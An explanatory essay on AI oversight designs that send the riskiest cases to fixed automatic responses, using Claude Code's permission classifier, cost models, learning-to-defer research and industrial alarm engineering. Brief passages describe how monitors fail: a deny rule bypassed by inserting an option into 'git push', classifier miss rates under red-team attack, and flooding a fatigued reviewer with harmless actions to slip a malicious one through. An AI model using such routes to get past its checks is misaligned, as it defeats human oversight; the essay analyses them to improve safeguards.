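# Why the most dangerous cases often skip human review in AI oversight designs

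## What the three-band design is and why it is criticised

In a three-band design, an automated system sorts cases by how dangerous they look. It lets low-risk cases through, holds medium-risk ones for a person to decide, and answers the highest-risk ones automatically with a response its designers chose beforehand, such as a block, a message with a crisis line's number, an account ban, an ambulance, or a shutdown. Critics object that people review the medium-risk cases but not the highest-risk ones, where mistakes do the most harm. Defenders reply that people already judged the highest-risk cases when they wrote the rule.

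### A coding agent's rules

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It combines a language model, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on the user's computer, with ordinary software around the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a command run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the program stop for the user's confirmation, and a deny rule makes it refuse. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. The surrounding software enforces these rules, and instructions to the model do not change them.

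"Auto mode", now the starting mode for interactive sessions, supplements the rules with a second model (a classifier) that judges most of the actions they leave open. One such action is the git push, which uploads a programmer's changes to a shared copy of the code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an ordinary push to the repository the agent is working in runs, but a force push, which can overwrite colleagues' work, does not run until the user asks for it specifically. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, while "force-push this branch" does.

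Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a "hard deny" category, which includes pushes that would send secrets to an outside destination. The classifier refuses these actions even when the user explicitly asks for them. A user who still wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or type the command personally, and an organisation can prevent the agent from ever taking the action by setting a deny rule that its staff cannot lift.

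The leaking push belongs to the top band, which holds the cases a system ranks as most severe, most urgent or most likely to be dangerous. Its automatic refusal is a fixed response. The force push belongs to the middle band, where cases wait for a person. The user's answer is review before action, because the user decides before anything takes effect. Claude Code also lists recent denials, and the user can tell the agent to retry one. This is later review, in which a person examines a case after the automatic response and can reverse that response or add to it. An override is any decision by a person to depart from the system's default or recommendation.

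A system raises a false alarm when it treats a harmless case as dangerous, and makes a miss when it treats a dangerous case as safe. Emergency medicine also uses the term under-triage for giving a case a lower urgency than it needs, which can happen even when staff have recognised that something is wrong.

The bands are not completely separate in practice. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user. In unattended runs where there is nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent continues working.

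A fixed response can be an answer from a weaker model rather than a refusal. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously, so that they would catch harmless requests too. At launch most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, so whether a question fell in this top band depended largely on its topic and only loosely on how dangerous it was.

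By the autumn the company had revised the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, biology requests fall back to the newer Opus 5. Users can switch the fallback off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose a weaker model. They can also report wrong blocks, which Anthropic uses to narrow the classifiers. Any review is therefore mostly of the rule, and a biologist who needs an answer that afternoon still gets it from the weaker model.

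Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a split like Anthropic's in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with a fixed boundary on what the agent can touch and a separate setting for which actions pause for a human. Nobody seems to have published a count of three-band designs, so it is unknown how common they are beyond such examples.

### What a single risk score mixes together

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Deciding whether to call a person requires at least two more quantities.

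Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder and its contents, and the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value appears nowhere in the conversation. Severity is how bad the loss would be if the folder held the customer records, which would be very bad. Probability is the chance that it holds those records rather than scratch files, say one in a hundred. Urgency is how much anyone would lose by waiting, which here is almost nothing. If the deletion were already running, the urgency would be extreme, but the severity would be the same. Uncertainty is how much is still unknown, and here looking up the variable's value would remove it. Claude Code blocks this kind of deletion by default until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out in full.

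Multiplying probability by severity hides these differences. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000,000 and a certain loss of $10,000 both have an expected loss of $10,000. A reviewer could find out in a minute whether the first case is harmless or ruinous. In the second, the reviewer has nothing to find out, though they may have to choose a remedy. Two cases with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how much a reviewer would add, and probability may affect that as much as severity does.

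The usefulness of a stated probability also depends on its calibration, which is how closely it matches how often the event happens. Among cases marked "one in a hundred", about one in a hundred should turn out badly. Language models' reports of their own confidence are a doubtful substitute for a calibrated probability. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, objects that a single confidence number combines how sound the reasoning is with how clearly the evidence points to the conclusion. Seck proposes recording the two separately, alongside mechanical checks such as how many of the required sources the system consulted.

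### The usual advice: more risk, more human involvement

Most published advice on oversight conflicts with the top band. In *AI and Human Oversight*, for example, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend more human involvement as risk rises, and illustrate this with clinical trials. At low risk, the system works alone while people monitor it ("human-on-the-loop"), as with software that processes reports of non-serious side effects. At medium or high risk, a person takes part in the decision ("human-in-the-loop"), such as a researcher who confirms which patients qualify for the trial. In sensitive or critical situations, people keep final authority ("human-in-command"), so when the software predicts a safety problem, the researcher approves, changes or rejects its recommendation. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review can slow the response to an emergency, but reply that oversight should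 be proportionate to the risk. That doesn't explain what to do when a case has both the highest risk and the shortest deadline, which is the situation top bands are meant for.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, come closer to an answer. They adapt MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, to the monitoring of AI agents, and they assess severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure touches, and for how long) as separate things. Severity has four levels:

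| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Halt automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | Materially wrong results or missed findings | Human review before anyone relies on the output |
| L3, marginal | Degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling |
| L4, negligible | Minimal effect | Automatic handling, or defer |

A test of the method covered 220 runs of an auditing agent with synthetic documents. The rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking, which cuts the reading by a factor of 43. These figures do not show whether those people would have judged the findings well.

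Seck's own system contrasts more clearly with the three-band design because it sends its hardest cases to a person. It handles appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Clear determinations go ahead, and 10% are sampled for later checking. Contested determinations, and some clear ones with high stakes, wait until a reviewer signs them off. Seck stresses the difference between a system whose output people can override and one that cannot act until a person has decided, and builds the second kind.

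The evidence for this design is slight. It comes from eleven cases, which Seck selected to expose the failures the system was built to prevent. The paper gives the accuracy as 10 out of 11, although its case-by-case results show two wrong determinations. Both had gone to the queue for human review, while two simpler systems sent none of their errors for review. The setting also favours a design that holds every grave case, because an insurance appeal can usually wait.

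European law leans the same way as the frameworks, though less far than people often suppose. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and its context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. They must also have the means to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends. The article explicitly requires review before action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum uses are exempt where the law considers this check disproportionate. Since people can reverse an output after the system has acted, an automatic top band with a working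 appeal does not look plainly unlawful under this text.

These duties also do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, and its test is how a decision affects the person subject to it. Under *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* (2016), people have a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain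 human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome, but this review comes after the decision. An automatic ban may be a significant decision about the banned user even when it responds to a real danger to others. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, a draft compromise among the member states no longer contains the plan to weaken Article 22.

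### The criticism, the defence and a middle view

Critics object that cases involving irreversible harm get the least human judgement. If the system misreads a harmless case, somebody receives the harshest treatment available without anyone having reviewed it. A human reader might notice, for example, that the "secrets" in a code push are dummy values from a test file. Even if the case is as grave as it seems, the response may be wrong, because the designers chose it without knowing anything about that particular case. In any imperfect ranking, the highest-scoring cases also include more than their share of those the detector has overrated, so an extreme score is a reason to look again as well as a reason to hurry. Reviewers spend their day on middling cases, so they have little practice with the worst ones when they do have to decide one.

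Defenders say that people made the judgement in advance, under better conditions. Those who wrote the rule had time, colleagues and past cases to consult, while a reviewer facing the fortieth prompt of the afternoon has none of these. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment, its researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

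This is strong evidence against asking people about everything, but weaker evidence for leaving them out of the top band. The testers were not working on their own code, and the dangerous command appeared unmarked among routine ones. Nobody tested people who see only the few cases that the classifier has flagged as grave. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, which suggests that people who see only those few cases might do better. The company still advises users to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on.

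The other part of the defence is that waiting can itself cause harm. This is obvious for an ambulance dispatcher, but delaying a git push by an hour rarely hurts anyone. Blocking the push is also a way of waiting, because the code stays where it was and a person can still let the push through the next day. Sending an ambulance or shutting down a plant, by contrast, changes the world at once, and closing an account may cut off somebody's livelihood before an appeal succeeds. The case for automation therefore depends heavily on which fixed response the designers chose. It helps to ask separately whether the case is really dangerous, whether there is time to ask a person, and whether the fixed response is the right one. A case can be undoubtedly dangerous and still leave an hour to think, or call for a different response.

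A middle position between the two camps is that the system should act at once and a person should review the action straight afterwards. In Boston and colleagues' catastrophic level, for example, the halt is automatic and the escalation goes out at the same time. This approach loses little speed and keeps a human decision about the particular case. It requires a first response that someone can undo, or that at least does little harm if it was mistaken. It also requires a person to actually review the denials, not just a system that lists them.

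### Three ways a grave case misses review

Only some of the grave cases that skip human review do so by design, such as the push that a hard deny blocks. The criticism of the three-band design applies to these cases, where a designer can move the boundary or add a later review.

In other cases the detector never flags the danger. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for commands beginning "git push" does not match the same push written with an extra option between the two words. The classifier also let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic cases, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. A case like this lands in the low band and runs, so putting a reviewer in charge of the top band would not catch it.

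Even when a case reaches a person, that person sometimes approves it without reading it. The log still shows a human decision, so an auditor who counts approvals would record the safeguard as working. More prompts would probably make this worse, since the testers' attention fell as their sessions went on.

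## A model of when human review is worth its cost

Whether a person should review a case before the system acts depends on what that person could change and what would be lost by waiting. A small cost model quantifies both.

### Three options and what each one costs

Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous. Letting a dangerous case through (a miss) causes a loss of M, and applying the fixed response to a harmless case (a false alarm) causes a loss of F. Assume for now that the response fully prevents the harm and that correct decisions cause no loss. The expected loss is then pM if the system lets the case through and (1 − p)F if it acts. Acting has the lower expected loss when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(M + F). If M = 100 and F = 10, in arbitrary units, the system should act on any case with more than a 1-in-11 chance (about 9%) of being dangerous.

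Adding a reviewer who always finds the truth removes whichever error the system was risking, which saves the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. The net benefit of review is that saving minus both the cost of the reviewer's time, R, and the harm that continues during the review. That harm is D if the danger is real, so it averages pD. The table sets D at 5 and R at zero.

| Chance of danger (p) | Let it through | Act automatically | Ask a person first | Net saving from asking |
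|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.09 | 9.00 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 95.00 | 0.50 | 4.75 | −4.25 |

Ignoring delay, review saves the most at the action threshold, where acting and not acting are equally bad. The saving there is about 9.1. At p = 0.95, only one case in twenty is a false alarm, and each false alarm carries a loss of 10, so a perfect reviewer saves 0.5 on average. Waiting for the review adds a loss of 4.75, so review makes the expected outcome worse.

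Human review therefore saves the most at the action threshold, which in this example is far from the middle of the scale. If a designer sent reviewers the cases scoring between 40% and 60%, each review would save between 1 and 4 units, while the cases where review saves more than 8 units would go unreviewed.

If the reviewer's time costs 1 unit, the model produces three bands. Below about 1%, a case isn't worth the reviewer's time. Between 1% and 60%, review is worthwhile, and above 60% the system should act alone. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a similar model for medicine, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests first, which corresponds to human review in this model.

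Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut, a Microsoft Research program, estimated from an email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the downsides of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. The three-band design is therefore reasonable in principle, although wrongly opening a calendar is much less harmful than most errors in a top band.

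### How much severity matters

Before accounting for delay, review can save at most MF/(M + F) on any case, which is always less than F, however severe the possible harm. Raising M from 100 to 10,000 increases this maximum only from 9.1 to just under 10. But it lowers the action threshold, where the saving peaks, from 9% to 0.1%. So when the possible harm is catastrophic and a false alarm does little damage, the cases most worth a person's time are ones that look almost certainly harmless.

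With a free and perfect reviewer, the upper edge of the review band is F/(F + D), or 67% with the figures above. This doesn't depend on M, so the size of the harm is not in itself a reason for a grave case to skip review. It should skip review because waiting would do a lot of damage or because a false alarm would do little.

Severity and the harm from delay often rise together. If D is always 5% of M, raising M to 1,000 raises D to 50, and the upper edge falls to 17%. But a leak that would ruin a company next week has a large M and a D close to zero for the next hour.

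### Changing the costs

A false alarm cost of 10 might suit an unnecessary warning message. Suppose instead that the fixed response is a ban or an arrest, and that F = 200. The action threshold rises to 67%. At p = 0.95, review now avoids an expected false alarm cost of 10 (5% of 200) for the same delay cost of 4.75, a net gain of 5.25. Review remains worthwhile until p reaches about 98%. Teaching slides by Mutlu on Horvitz's work similarly reserve action without asking for cases with high confidence and low cost.

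The delay cost also needs revising when an action can be held, because pD assumes that harm continues while the person decides. A held force push does no damage during the wait, so delay is a cost only when the push is harmless. If delaying a harmless push costs 1 unit, the expected delay cost at p = 0.95 is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for refusing the push without review. Review is worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs less than the difference, 0.45.

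This explains some advice that looks like the opposite of a top band. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent stop for human review if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Even a highly confident agent has to ask before deleting files. The rule makes sense because the danger comes from the agent's own action.

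When harm would continue during a review, the system can act first and have a person check immediately afterwards. Say a wrongful ban causes a loss of 200 if it stands and 20 if a reviewer lifts it within the hour. At p = 0.95, the average loss is 10 for an unreviewed ban, 4.75 for review before action, and 1 plus the reviewer's time for a ban with prompt later review. This doesn't work for an arrest, which nobody can undo an hour later the way a reviewer can lift a ban.

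### Choosing whether to act and choosing how

The model so far has included only one possible response, so a reviewer has nothing to add when the danger is certain (p = 1). With two or more possible responses, review can be worthwhile even then.

Suppose an intruder is definitely inside a company's server. In 70% of such cases, the intruder is copying files out. Cutting the server's network connection then limits the loss to 10, while cancelling the stolen password and leaving the connection open leads to a loss of 60. In the other 30%, the intruder has planted a program that wipes the disks when the connection drops, so cutting the connection leads to a loss of 60 and cancelling the password to a loss of 10. The average loss is 25 from cutting the connection and 45 from cancelling the password, so a sensible designer makes cutting the connection the fixed response. A reviewer who can tell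 the two situations apart reduces the average loss from 25 to 10, while the delay for review adds a loss of 5.

If the disk-wiping program turns up in only 2% of cases, the fixed response costs 11 on average. The reviewer then saves only 1, which isn't worth the wait. The value of review depends on how much the dangerous cases differ in the response they need, which a danger score doesn't measure.

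A response can also fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical thresholds to treatments that sometimes do not work. In the cost model with M = 100 and F = 10, a response that works half the time leaves an expected cost of 48 at p = 0.95, nearly all of it from real dangers that the response did not stop. A reviewer who can use only the same response still saves just 0.5, while one who can choose a response that works saves far more than the delay costs.

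When a system is unsure what to do, it can take a milder automatic action instead of asking for human review. For example, when LookOut could not work out which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week. A milder action may help less in a typical case but do much less damage in an unusual one.

### When the stated probability is wrong

The model treats p as the true frequency of danger. If a system reports 95% for its top band but only 60% of those cases are dangerous, review prevents an expected loss of 4 and adds a loss of 3 through delay, so it is worthwhile even when false alarms do little harm. The break-even point is again 67%. For the wrongful ban it is about 98%, so even slight overconfidence can make skipping review a mistake.

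When dangerous actions are rare, it is easy to greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged action is dangerous. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms across a million harmless actions, which may outnumber the correct flags. Suppose 100 dangerous actions occur among that million and the detector catches 90 of them. A flagged action then has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. At the original costs, the automatic response is the worst of the three options for such a case, because it costs 9.9 and letting the action through costs 0.9. A designer who takes "1% false positives" to mean "99% sure" would therefore fill the top band with mostly harmless cases.

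*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the problem in eight language models, using records of human decisions such as loan approvals and ratings of toxic comments. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers first recorded how often a model escalated when the prompt stated a prediction's likely accuracy. They then removed that figure and worked out what accuracy the model's behaviour implied. The implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was close to correct on average, at 80% against a true 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low in one loan condition to 27 points too high in one involving toxic comments.

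Current models are much stronger than those eight, and their errors may be smaller. Another result is more likely to hold for them. After the researchers trained a small model to calculate the expected costs, it made the right choice almost every time when the prompt gave the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Estimating p is harder than calculating whether to escalate once p is known.

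Even an accurate average for a band can be wrong for some of the cases in it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, from novel ones, which differ too much from the training data for the model to be reliable. A novel case can still get an extreme score. Suppose nine-tenths of the cases in a top band are familiar and all dangerous, and the other tenth are novel and half of them dangerous. The band is 95% dangerous, and reviewing all of it loses 4.25 a case, as before, but reviewing only the novel cases saves 2.5 on each. A designer who can detect novelty separately from danger can therefore review those cases and skip the rest.

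### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers also make mistakes, which add more to the cost of review in some bands than in others. Suppose a reviewer gets one case in twenty wrong, whether it is dangerous or harmless. At p = 0.09, with the original costs, these mistakes add about 0.9 to the cost of review, which still saves about 7.6. At p = 0.95 they add nearly 4.8, almost all of it from dangerous cases that the reviewer releases. Using this reviewer exactly breaks even in the wrongful ban example, where a perfect reviewer saved 5.25.

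Here, greater severity does weaken the case for review. If M is 1,000, the same reviewer's wrongful releases cause a loss of 47.5 per top-band case. Anthropic's paid testers, who let through 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown, would do far worse.

Assuming a fixed error rate somewhat understates what reviewers can do. Mungan makes the equivalent point about medical tests in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. The usual threshold model treats a test as a yes-or-no answer with fixed accuracy, but many tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. A reviewer who knows that a case comes from the top band can likewise demand strong evidence before clearing it. Suppose such a reviewer clears only one dangerous case in 200 but leaves 30% of the wrongful bans in place.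 Review before action is then worth about 1.8 units a case again. Experiments can test whether reviewers really adjust their standards this way.

### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

Handing doubtful cases to a person has a long history in pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analyses the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify a case, and how its errors trade off against its refusals. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the system refuses whenever p, the probability of one of the classes, lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it refuses between 0.2 and 0.8, and it assigns cases at 0.81 and 0.96 to the same class without refusing either.

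Chow's rule is the cost model with equal costs for misses and false alarms, a fixed cost for review and no delay. With equal costs, the refusals fall in the middle of the scale, which may partly explain the habit of reviewing middling scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

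A fixed penalty for refusing a case does not depend on who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the actual performance of the person who receives the case, and called the result "learning to defer". Their example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. Under a reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But the program should decide them itself, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at them, and it should hand over even cases it is fairly confident about if the doctor is especially good at them. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

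*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which every error counts the same. The machine should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right on the case. A machine with a 95% chance of being right should therefore defer to an expert who is right 99% of the time on such cases, but one with a 60% chance should not defer if the expert is right only half the time.

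Chow's rule selects cases for human review by doubt, and learning to defer selects them by the difference between the machine's and the person's expected errors. Neither rule would send a person an extremely severe case if there were no doubt about it and the person had no advantage. Mozannar and Sontag's general version of learning to defer lets the loss from an error vary from case to case. Severity then multiplies the difference in expected errors, which makes the choice between machine and person more important, but it doesn't show which of the two errs less. If the machine errs on 1% of the most severe cases, the reviewer errs on 5%, and each error carries a loss of 1,000, handing those cases to the reviewer raises the expected loss by 40 a case. If the error rates are swapped, it lowers the expected loss by 40 a case.

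### A queue that fills during an emergency

Reviewers' time is limited, which matters most when many dangerous cases arrive together. Suppose each review takes five minutes, and every five minutes of delay does 5 units of harm if the danger is real. The tenth case in the queue waits fifty minutes for a decision, so its D is 50. With F = 10, the upper edge of the review band falls from 67% to 17% for that case, so a threshold set for a short queue is too high for a long one.

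Each case in the queue also delays the ones behind it. A case placed ahead of nine others, each with a 30% chance of being dangerous, adds 13.5 units of expected delay cost (9 × 0.3 × 5). That is more than any single review can save at these costs, which is at most 9.1 units.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds this effect into the rule. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month. In the paper's model, software first decides whether a post stays up, then adds it to the review queue only if the expected loss from leaving that decision unreviewed exceeds the estimated loss from the extra congestion. The software estimates congestion from the number of similar posts already waiting. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds, which the paper shows can be inefficient because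 they do not adjust to changes in the number of incoming posts or available reviewers.

Their other objection to fixed thresholds supports the critics of the top band. Review is most useful on borderline posts only if all types of post vary equally around their average. Imagine a type in which half the posts do 100 units of harm and half do 60 units of good. The average is 20 units of harm, so the software removes them all, losing an expected 30 units of good per post. Another type splits evenly between 1 unit of harm and 1 unit of good. Its average is exactly on the threshold, and either decision loses an expected 0.5 units per post. The reviewer should spend the time on the first type, although its average is far from the threshold. However, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always see the truth, so their model probably overstates the value of review.

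Other work on congestion also supports narrowing the review band under load. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models a service provider who can keep testing each customer while others wait. Under certain conditions, the range of beliefs that justifies another test shrinks as the queue grows. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, however, participants stopped gathering information too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. That is a reason to build the adjustment into the software instead of leaving it to the reviewer on duty.

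A long queue may also make the reviewer less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer of coding-agent actions who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the software escalated all 125 actions, and 42% when it escalated 64% of them. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, adding 50 harmless actions did not help the attacker. Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulation shows that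 escalating every action can backfire, but it doesn't establish the workload at which this happens.

Automatic action is still not necessarily safe in a crisis. An emergency can raise F as well as D if the response is scarce, because an ambulance sent to a false alarm cannot go to anyone else. A single fault may also cause a surge by making hundreds of harmless cases look dangerous at once. A person who checks two or three of these cases soon after the automatic response may be able to reverse the response to the rest together.

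### When skipping review is right

Skipping review before action is right when a reviewer's expected benefit is smaller than the cost of asking. The benefit is (1 − p)F plus whatever a better choice of response would save. The cost is pD plus R plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Evidence from working systems can test this at several points:

- The top band must really be as dangerous as its label. Outcomes for cases in each score band, as in mammogram screening, can establish this, whereas a chatbot's rating of its own confidence may be uninformative.
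- Harm must continue during the wait, and quickly enough to matter. An industrial operator, for instance, may need longer to respond than the plant allows.
- A wrong response must be cheap, or somebody must reverse it soon enough that most of the cost never arises.
- The same response must suit nearly every case in the band, including the unusual ones.
- Where one of these conditions fails, the available reviewers must still be good enough to do better than the rule, at the workload they would actually have.

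## Why alarm engineers give the last step to a machine

Fuel depots, chemical plants and nuclear power stations used a version of the three-band design long before AI systems did. Ordinary controls correct small deviations, and an alarm calls an operator to deal with larger ones. If the danger keeps growing, an automatic "trip" shuts the process down without human approval. Engineers and regulators have set out in some detail when a trip may act alone and how far they trust the operator to fix the problem first.

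### Twelve minutes in a filling tank

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded, as Chambers and Pearson recount in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (2011). Industry and regulators then worked on new guidance. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) shows how to set a tank's alarm levels. One of its examples is a tank 20 metres high that takes in up to 1,200 cubic metres of fuel an hour, so the level can rise by 4 centimetres a minute.

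| Fuel level | What should happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 19.02 m | The normal control system, including its operator, ends the transfer | 5 minutes |
| 19.22 m | An alarm sounds and the operator stops the flow | 5 minutes |
| 19.42 m | A trip stops the flow automatically | 2 minutes |
| 19.50 m | The tank's floating roof hits a fixed part inside the tank | None left |

If the operator misses the alarm, two minutes remain, and the designers reserve them for the automatic trip, which acts without human approval. Those two minutes include time for someone in the control room to close a second valve if the trip fails.

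Fuel passes the alarm level before it reaches the trip level, so an operator has normally had five minutes to deal with the problem before the machine takes over. A software classifier, however, can place a code push in the top band immediately, without anyone having dealt with it at the middle stage.

### How long an operator needs

The main documents on alarms are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, describes EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 as effectively mandatory in high-hazard industries and says that IEC 62682 now embodies them. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 is *Alarm Systems* (2024). In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recognises IEC 62682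 as good practice.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for operators to carry it out before the situation escalates. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines the available time as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences. If designers cannot say what the operator should do, the signal should not be an alarm, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector.

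The Process Safety Leadership Group divides an operator's response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, which must all be finished before the process passes the "point of no return". It tells analysts to allow for new operators and for experienced ones who have never seen the alarm. On a well-run site, every operator may be new to the alarm because the emergency has never happened. The group therefore wants regular drills and advises caution about relying on an operator who would have to consult a supervisor first.

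Atkinson describes what can happen when the last step is left to a person. In 2010, many gas alarms went off at once on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform. The operator on duty, who had 18 months' experience, had to assess them and sound the general alarm. According to Atkinson, the operator was overwhelmed and never sounded it, and 11 people died.

Nuclear regulators are stricter about time. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in under 30 minutes. The plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without human action. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that cautious safety analyses should not count on operators' actions in the control room for at least 30 minutes, or out in the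 plant for at least 60.

ONR's reason is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. The 30-minute figure is a design rule meant to make engineers build systems large enough to cope without operators, for example with enough cooling water in the tank. It does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need.

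During the 30 minutes, operators can still start a safety system early or step in when one fails. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the signal that started it continues.

ONR accepts some exceptions. A crane driver may be trusted to react much faster, because the driver is already in control of the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. The rule also does not cover severe accidents, which exceed what the plant was designed to withstand. Operators may have to act early in those, but ONR wants inspectors to treat any reliance on this with "considerable caution", because staff have met such events only in exercises and on limited simulators. Nuclear engineers automate the response to grave faults they have foreseen and depend more on people for faults beyond those, and an AI system's top band may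 contain both kinds.

### What the operator is worth in the calculations

Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident would get past every safeguard. They multiply the yearly frequency of each initiating fault by the probability that each layer fails when needed. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) applies the method to a vessel that could burst and cause a fatal fire if it overfilled and the pressure rose too far.

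Overfilling can start in two ways. An operator who fills the vessel by hand twice a year makes a mistake one time in ten, which gives 0.2 mistakes a year. Three layers then stand in the way:

- an alarm, to which the operator fails to respond one time in ten;
- an automatic pressure control, which also fails one time in ten;
- a relief valve, which fails one time in a hundred.

Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 fatal accidents a year, assuming that somebody is always nearby during filling.

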